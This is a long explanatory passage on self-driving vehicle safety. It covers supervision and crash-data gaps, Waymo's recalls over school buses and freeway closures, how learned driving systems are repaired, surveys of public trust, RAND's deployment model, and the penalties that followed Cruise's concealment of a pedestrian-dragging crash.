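Crash reports record the failures that supervisors missed, but the failures they caught are mostly not publicly recorded. NHTSA's files would contain the same kinds of crashes whether owners using Autopilot had caught half of all dangerous failures or 99 of every 100. In Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*, Mueller said that many frequent users had suddenly had to take over because the car did something unexpected. An estimate of how well people supervise should include these takeovers, but few are reported to regulators.

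The crash count is incomplete too. NHTSA found that Tesla received data mainly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired, and an airbag fires in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NTSB (2026) criticized the lack of a federal requirement for these systems to record data, and said manufacturers were not sufficiently aware of crashes they should have reported.

In California's disengagement reports for 2018, which the state has since abandoned, Waymo reported one disengagement in about 11,000 miles and Apple about one per mile. These figures don't show which company's cars were safer, because the two drove on different roads and had different ideas of what to report. A cautious operator also takes over more often than a careless one in the same car. Within one company, with the same routes and instructions, a falling count can be a useful sign of progress, but it doesn't show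 which takeovers prevented a crash.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, nearly all with trained operators aboard. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, some of them very slight. Simulations predicted 29 more contacts if the operators had not stepped in.

That makes about 3 contacts per million miles with supervision and 8 without. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, a count that leaves out most slight contacts. Trained people can therefore supervise a test fleet with a low crash rate, and in this one they appear to have prevented more than half of the contacts. That estimate depends on Waymo's simulations, and the operators could have done little about some of the 18 contacts, such as those in which another driver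 hit a Waymo car from behind. The operators were also paid staff whose employer could watch them work. Uber monitored its operator only nominally, and private owners have no employer watching them drive.

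## Whether a fault can be repaired when its cause is unclear

A programmer who finds a mistake in ordinary code can change the faulty lines and explain why the mistake won't happen again. Developers of a learned driver may have no such lines to change, so they alter the network or the software around it and watch whether the mistake returns. The best public evidence on such repairs is Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026. The company updated its cars to stop them from passing school buses and entering freeway construction zones, but the cars later did both again.

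### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

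In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the fault to an August 20 software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on. Engineers found this in October while investigating why Waymo's cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, outside its normal release schedule. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, the last on November 14, and no collisions.

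By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Robot Report says five of the incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses pick up and drop off students. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would agree. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company said its updates had meaningfully improved performance, Shepardson (2025) reports in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving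 Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*. Waymo filed a software recall on December 10.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus facing the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car sent remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The software had stopped the car correctly, but a worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

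On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's recall fix was adequate. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the known school bus incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

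The fix may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer. The installation ended only eight weeks after the first known case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 25 in the next 30 weeks of school. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to about 0.8. That would fit Waymo's claim of a meaningful improvement, although the update would not have solved the problem.

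Waymo now says it has made significant improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March. At its autumn 2025 rate, it would have received more than 30 in the school weeks between April and early November. If the claim is right, and police and schools are still issuing tickets as they did before, this is the closest thing to a lasting repair in the company's recent record, though it apparently took more than one attempt.

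### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracks and responds to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

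In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) says the software had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone. In the version NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised software improvements but gave few details. By July 2, it had listed better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, lower speeds when a car might be inside one, and more ways for remote staff to help. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and every driverless vehicle had the new software by June 29.

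In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permits, barring it from the state's freeways starting November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the department called the driverless freeway service an imminent hazard to public safety and noted that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

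Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 19, it filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo cars entered 11 times, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that Waymo is still working on a remedy. The second recall concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which something temporarily hid an officer from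 a Waymo car that was obeying the officer's directions. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6.

### How engineers repair a learned driver

Waymo's filings describe what its updates changed in the cars' behavior, but not whether engineers retrained a network, wrote a rule or did both.

Engineers can retrain a network without knowing why it went wrong. They collect or simulate scenes like the one it got wrong, add them to the training data and adjust the weights until it responds correctly. But the same weights also affect how it responds to other scenes. For example, a toy network might have two inputs, one for a large stopped vehicle ahead and one for an extended stop arm. It adds up the weights of the inputs that are present, and the car waits if the total is above 1. At first the car drives past school buses, so engineers train the network on school-bus scenes until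 the total reaches 2, to leave a margin. Both inputs are present in all of these scenes, so standard training raises both weights by the same amount.

| | Weight: large stopped vehicle | Weight: stop arm | School bus | Parked truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8, drives past | 0.5, drives past |
| After retraining | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0, waits | 1.1, waits |

The car now waits for school buses, but it also gets stuck behind parked trucks. Engineers could prevent this by including parked trucks in the training data, if they thought of it. In a real network with millions of unlabeled weights, they can't look up which other scenes a change will affect. Retraining can also teach the wrong cue. A network that learns to wait whenever it sees yellow paint will stop behind an empty school bus parked for the night.

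Engineers can instead add a rule, for example to a runtime monitor, without changing the network. But a rule can cause trouble when something else in the system changes. Waymo's feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles existed before August 2025, and the fault appeared only when new predictions fed into it. Priorities can also conflict. If engineers make a car less likely to cross a line of cones, it may brake hard for a stalled vehicle it would previously have steered around.

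The fastest repair is usually to narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive itself. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads at times and in places where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a final remedy for the 3,791 recalled vehicles when it filed the report in May.

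A company can impose a restriction like this without understanding the network, but it has to know where and when the danger will arise. Weather forecasts and published roadwork schedules help, but a schedule is no use if a crew sets out its cones an hour early. Restrictions can also move the risk elsewhere, since a car that stays off the freeway has to take streets with junctions and pedestrians.

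After any of these repairs, engineers run regression tests, which repeat scenes the previous version handled well to check that the new version still does. These tests can miss a new fault if they include too few relevant scenes. Suppose an update makes a car mishandle 1 in 100 stopped school buses. A set of 50 school-bus scenes has about a 60% chance of missing the fault, and 300 scenes would reduce that chance to 5%. Engineers need a similar number of scenes for every other situation the update might affect, including those where they have no reason to expect a problem. The school-bus fault in Waymo's August release reached the road despite whatever tests Waymo ran.

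### Why the mistakes happened again

People who want the system understood first can easily explain the record by arguing that engineers who cannot fully trace a network's decisions may fix one cause of a mistake and miss another that produces the same behavior. The June freeway filing fits this explanation because its use of "and/or" leaves open which of two failures sent the cars between the cones. The form's field for the cause is blank. But Waymo may know more than it told NHTSA, and the seven cars may not all have failed for the same reason.

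The school-bus case supports the explanation less well. Waymo identified the release that introduced the fault and described, step by step, how it made the cars move. Its engineers could probably do this because they can read the predictions the system produces. The later incidents may have had different causes. In the one NTSB has described, a remote worker gave a wrong answer immediately before the violation. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA's query is partly meant to find the causes of the later incidents.

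Another possible explanation is that the incidents differed. The Phoenix cars missed signs on closed ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones from the next lane. A fix for one might not work for the other, even in software that engineers fully understand. Waymo's fleet also grew by about half between the December 2025 and November 2026 recalls, so new incidents could occur even if each car made fewer mistakes.

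The company's decisions may also have mattered. It kept driving at school times after Austin asked it to stop, and it returned to freeways nine days after it began installing the June update. Longer restrictions would have prevented some of the later incidents, even if no one had learned more about the network.

Waymo says its cars entered closed lanes because of unusual circumstances, and it cites its low rate of injury crashes. But that rate is weak evidence of whether the company can fix a particular fault.

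Outsiders could judge the repairs much better if Waymo published how many stopped school buses and closed lanes its cars had handled correctly before and after each update. California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company will continue testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. As with the night crossing, the cars would have to handle about 3,000 closed lanes without a mistake, all with the same software, to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

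### One update for a whole fleet

Even if repairs sometimes fail, self-driving cars have an advantage over human drivers, because one successful repair corrects every car. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* points out that Waymo owns its fleet, so it doesn't depend on owners to install updates. The June update reached the fleet in two weeks. A ticket for one of the five drivers who passed the Austin school bus alongside the Waymo car would not change how the other four drive. If a company needs three attempts to fix a fault, its cars may still end up breaking the law less often than people do. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the December recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures.

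Updates spread faults just as quickly. The August release gave the school-bus fault to the whole driverless fleet.

Companies can limit this risk by installing new software on a few cars first, but rare faults take a long time to appear in a small group. The school-bus fault led to 12 citations in about seven weeks. A tenth of the fleet would have received about one citation in six weeks, which might not have looked like a pattern. Waymo's monitoring catches cases that police and school cameras miss, which would shorten the wait. The company could also send the trial cars past school buses, but only if it already suspected that the update had changed how they behave around buses.

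## How safe the public wants the cars to be and what its trust rests on

People who share the road with a self-driving car may not trust or accept it, even if its safety record is excellent. Trustworthiness is how well the car does what people depend on it to do. Trust is an attitude toward the car, and acceptance is what people are willing to do or allow, such as riding in a robotaxi or letting a company test one on their street. People can have either trust or acceptance without the other. A nervous passenger may accept a ride because it is the quickest way home, and someone who trusts the cars may oppose them to protect taxi drivers' jobs.

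*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that another person or a machine will help them achieve their goals when they are vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, as the drivers on Volvo's test track did when they waited for the car to steer around an object. Too little leads them to reject a system that would help them. Calibrated trust also varies with the situation, so a passenger who has it would trust Waymo's cars more at an ordinary intersection than near a closed freeway lane.

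Lee and See write that trust can rest on information about how well a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. They add that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. People can learn little about how a self-driving car makes its decisions, so their trust has to rest mostly on its record and on the conduct of the company behind it.

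### What recent surveys found

YouGov polled 1,000 British adults in October 2025, and 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi in any situation. Another 22% would feel comfortable only in good weather. If price and convenience were equal, 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver and 6% a driverless one. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, found Britons the most wary of the eight, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. The higher figure doesn't show that unease grew over the year, because the 2025 question let people say that it depended on the weather. In a 2021 YouGov poll, 73% of Britons also said they would feel uncomfortable as passengers.

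American opinion has not changed much either. In *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, Puma reports that 13% of US drivers surveyed by the motoring organization AAA in 2025 would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, while six in ten were afraid to. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, AAA questioned 888 adults, and the share who would trust riding in one had been 15% in 2022. Results from surveys this small could differ by about this much through chance alone. AAA Oregon/Idaho reports that 74% had heard of robotaxis and 53% would not choose to ride in one.

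Knowing more about the technology does not seem to be enough to make people trust it. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) presents an annual US confidence index compiled with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, 58% of Americans correctly defined full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but the index stayed at 39 out of 100.

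The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses a larger series of annual surveys designed to represent the whole country. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers who knew something about vehicle automation came to trust driver assistance more and to see it as safer. They also became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars, but more comfortable with automated trains. These changes in attitudes toward cars are nearly the reverse of what the crash data support, since IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, while Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the questions were about fully automated vehicles in general, and no other company has published a record like Waymo's.

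People are more favorable toward testing and regulating self-driving cars than toward riding in them. Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, reports that Torontonians would let Waymo test its cars in the city, but only with a human driver at the wheel. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that Londoners mostly feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars, yet tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a staff member on board.

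Trust and acceptance can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them would consider using it. The public also has concerns besides safety. Britons' greatest fear about driverless cars is job losses, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026).

### Whether riding changes people's minds

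People who have ridden in a robotaxi are much more confident in self-driving cars than people who have not. ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis* reports a 2024 JD Power study in which 76% of riders felt confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle. Among people who had not ridden in a robotaxi, 34% of those in robotaxi cities and 20% of those in the general population felt confident. The robotaxi cities surveyed were Dallas, Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. JD Power concluded that experience is a main reason people trust the vehicles.

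Self-selection could produce the same gap, because confident people are more likely to book a ride. A University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in spring 2026 found that only 5% had recently used an autonomous ride service (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). If 5% of people in JD Power's cities had ridden, confident riders would make up about 4% of residents, and confident people who had never ridden about 32%. Even if riding changed nobody's mind, there would be more than enough confident people to account for all the riders.

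The higher confidence of non-riders in robotaxi cities is better evidence that familiarity increases confidence, since these people did not choose to ride. But companies chose the cities, and people there may already have been more open to the technology. In Los Angeles, most residents remain skeptical of the cars' safety despite living among them.

Riding in a robotaxi may raise people's trust even though the national index is flat. In 2023, JD Power reported an index of 67 for robotaxi riders and 37 for everyone else. If riding caused that whole 30-point gap and 2% of Americans had ridden, the national index would rise by only 0.6 points.

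A better test measures the same people's trust before and after a ride. In *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (2018), Xu and colleagues had 300 students ride in an automated car on a test track in China, and the students trusted it more afterwards. So experience probably accounts for part of the gap. But one uneventful ride provides almost no evidence about how safe a car is. A car that crashed 100 times as often as human drivers, or about 400 times per million miles, would still complete 99.8% of five-mile trips without a crash. Riding can therefore raise people's trust without making it better match the car's actual safety.

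### How much safer people say the cars must be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) measured the safety people demand without asking them to name a number. They surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, randomly assigning about half to questions about human-driven vehicles and the rest to the same questions about self-driving ones. Each person rated a series of traffic risks as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept" (Insurance Journal, 2018).

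For each group, the researchers fitted a curve showing how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk rose. They then used the curves to find the risk that a given share would accept from each kind of vehicle. The ratio of the two risks is how many times safer the self-driving vehicle must be. They concluded that people wanted it to be four to five times as safe.

Liu called this single survey "not conclusive" in an interview (*Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*). Liu, Wang and Vincent then repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the answers for three kinds of harm (*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*).

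| Harm | South Korea: times as safe as human driving | China: times as safe as human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars, which meets the demand in both countries. Waymo's injury rate is only 47% to 63% lower in the less favorable comparison with IIHS's benchmarks, which would not meet the demand in South Korea. A car could also satisfy the UN rules, which require it to match a careful human driver, and still be less safe than these respondents wanted.

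The ratios are more believable than the absolute risks people said they would accept. Half of the Chinese respondents accepted a yearly risk of death from human driving of no more than about 2 in a million, but the actual risk was about 188 in a million. People who ride in cars every day evidently live with far more risk than they call acceptable. The interviewers also recruited people in places such as parks and shopping malls, so the samples may not represent either country.

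Liu and colleagues also examined why people treat human and automated drivers differently. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi whose driver, human or automated, was exactly as safe as the average human driver. Students accepted less risk from the automated taxi even though its stated safety was the same, and a statistical analysis linked this to lower trust rather than greater fear.

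In the first survey reported in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), 1,745 Americans gave the minimum safety they would require from a ride-hailing car, driven either by software or by a human. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The researchers also asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent, and the median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from the car.

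If a few reckless drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people can be right to think they crash less often than average. But only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, so Shariff and colleagues asked another 896 people what percentage of US drivers they were safer than. The typical respondent said 76%. The same attitude appears in Britain, where 73% of drivers in a 2025 survey trusted their own judgment more than a self-driving car's, according to *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025).

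Shariff and colleagues then tested whether overconfidence causes the high demands. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. This lowered people's rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and lowered the safety they required of a human driver, but it made no detectable difference to the safety they required of a self-driving car. So overconfidence goes along with high demands on self-driving cars but may not cause them. Overall, people wanted the self-driving car to be safer than about 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for a human driver.

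These numbers come from hypothetical questions, and some of the wording was confusing. The second survey illustrated "50% safer" as half the lifetime risk of dying in a crash, then asked what percentage of drivers the car should be safer than. A car that is safer than half of all drivers may have far fewer crashes than average or only slightly fewer, depending on how much the worst drivers raise the average.

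### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

If people refuse anything less than a nearly perfect car, and regulators follow them, people may die because of the delay. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modeled this in 500 scenarios for the United States, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
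|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Safety reaches 90% better than today's drivers | 2035 | At introduction |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Introducing the cars early saved more lives in every scenario over the long run, and in most scenarios over the short run. This is partly because the cars start replacing human drivers sooner, and partly because Kalra and Groves assumed that software improves faster when more cars are driving. They also assumed that most buyers are skeptical at first, so low demand for cars that are only slightly safer does not refute their model.

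A more important assumption is that the cars really are safer when they go on sale, although Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to check this. A serious crash could also turn the public against the whole industry. Even if such a backlash ended the early program before it saved anyone, and late introduction carried no such risk, the early policy would save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded about 47%. Kalra thought the best policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. RAND discloses that her husband co-founded the self-driving company Nuro and says that this did not influence the research.

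Events have followed neither scenario. Nobody could buy a self-driving car in 2020, and Tesla owners still have to supervise their cars. Waymo achieved its low injury rate with a few thousand robotaxis. A company can apparently develop a good self-driving car without first selling millions of mediocre ones, though Waymo did need years of driving on public streets.

### What explanations do to trust and to driving

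*Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) lists the opacity of the cars' decisions as one of three obstacles to adoption. If that is right, explanations should help. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo and colleagues tested explanations on 64 people in a simulated car that could brake by itself. Just before it braked, some heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and the rest heard nothing.

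People who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers liked this message best. Those who heard both drove most safely but also had more negative feelings. A company that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would therefore have given only the reason, even though giving both led to safer driving.

The timing of explanations also matters. For *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du and colleagues had 32 people ride in a simulated automated car. Trust was higher when the car explained its actions before taking them, but anxiety and mental workload were no different. Since the car was doing the driving, the result shows that explanations can raise trust without making anyone safer. In the 2026 simulator experiment, showing drivers the car's planned path likewise raised their trust but did not significantly improve how often they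 caught the car's mistakes.

Some features that make people trust a self-driving car more are not evidence that it is safe. In *The mind in the machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley gave a simulated self-driving car a name, a gender and a voice, and people trusted it more than the same car without them.

Passengers also judge a car's driving by the explanations it gives. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives with explanations that sometimes contained errors. People rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanations had errors, although it drove identically. This would be sensible if the explanations came from the process that controls the car, but a driving model's stated reasons may have little to do with the path it takes. A car could therefore lose trust because of a bad explanation or gain it through a fluent one.

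Explanations that honestly reveal a car's mistakes can make passengers anxious, which gives companies a commercial reason to prefer vaguer ones. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza and colleagues tested explanations of differing detail on 39 passengers in a simulator. Passengers became more anxious when the explanations were specific enough to reveal that the car had misperceived something. If the car really is making mistakes, that anxiety may be proportionate to the risk.

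An explanation is useful to someone supervising a car if it helps them act in time. A robotaxi passenger usually can't do much except ask the car to stop, so explanations during the ride mostly affect comfort. A passenger deciding whether to get in would learn more from the company's record in similar conditions.

### What Cruise left out

In the San Francisco accident of October 2, 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of the driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car then began to pull over, dragging her at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

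Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the mayor's office the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. Staff planned to play the full video rather than describe the dragging themselves, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

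The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned from another agency that the car had moved again, and that it received the full video only on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video on October 3. On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and financial penalties followed.

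| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report, which Cruise admitted submitting |

These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing increasing competition and the cost of expansion, so the concealment was probably not the only reason the business ended.

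### Candor and understanding

The Cruise and Waymo cases suggest that regulators will tolerate an unexplained fault more readily than a concealed one. Cruise lost its permits, but not because nobody could explain the crash. Within about five weeks, it had identified the error and recalled the software in 950 cars. Waymo has not publicly explained why its cars keep entering closed freeway lanes, but it reported the problem, and California restricted only its freeway driving. However, the cases also differ in that Cruise's car had seriously injured someone and Waymo had a much longer safety record.

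A bad crash can reduce public trust even when the company is candid and there is no cover-up like Cruise's. Shariff and colleagues cite AAA polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. They attribute the rise partly to fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla.

Companies can make the loss worse by promising too much. Shariff and colleagues describe research on betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially strongly to harm from something meant to protect us. In one experiment, people awarded more damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. In another, they preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may therefore face more anger when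 one kills somebody. Shariff and colleagues suggest that the industry emphasize safety less in its promises.

That may be good marketing advice, but people still need safety information to decide whether to accept the cars. A better response is to publish failures along with successes. The cities, states and operators interviewed for DDOT's *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026), a report for Washington, DC's transport department, stressed public engagement and consistent data reporting. The UN's new rules also aim to strengthen public trust, according to UN News, but mainly by making companies report to authorities.

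Candor probably matters more to public acceptance than a technical explanation, because most people will never be able to judge how a network works but can judge whether a company told them about a crash. The evidence for this comes from a few cases, mostly involving regulators. Researchers could test it by describing the same crash to randomly chosen groups and varying only whether the company disclosed it promptly and whether it could explain the cause.

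### Whether the public must consent first

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because the cars had got in the way of firefighters. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

People who think self-driving cars should be deployed only with the public's consent point out that pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot choose which cars they encounter. RAND's argument troubles them because it relies on cars improving partly by driving among people who never agreed to take part. *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2023), treats who decides what is safe enough, and on what data, as the most important ethical issue. A company that needs the public's permission also has a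 reason to be open with the public.

Opponents answer that pedestrians never consented to drunk drivers either, and that more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016 while developers were still testing. They also doubt that opinion surveys are a sensible basis for a standard. China would have to ban human drivers if it held them to the limits its survey respondents chose. People who don't want to ride in a robotaxi could also deny one to a blind neighbor who has no other easy way to get to work.

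The survey results depend too much on wording to base a legal limit on them, but that doesn't mean officials should ignore the public. Voters already influence other risky activities through the governments they elect, though no individual has a veto. The argument that the cars save lives also applies only to a company with good evidence that its cars are safer, as Waymo has for injuries on city streets.

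A community can also give limited permission. Torontonians, for example, accept testing with a human driver, and California allows Waymo on city streets but not on freeways. The community can then allow more as the evidence improves, but it can decide properly only if companies report their failures, including those that outsiders would not otherwise discover.
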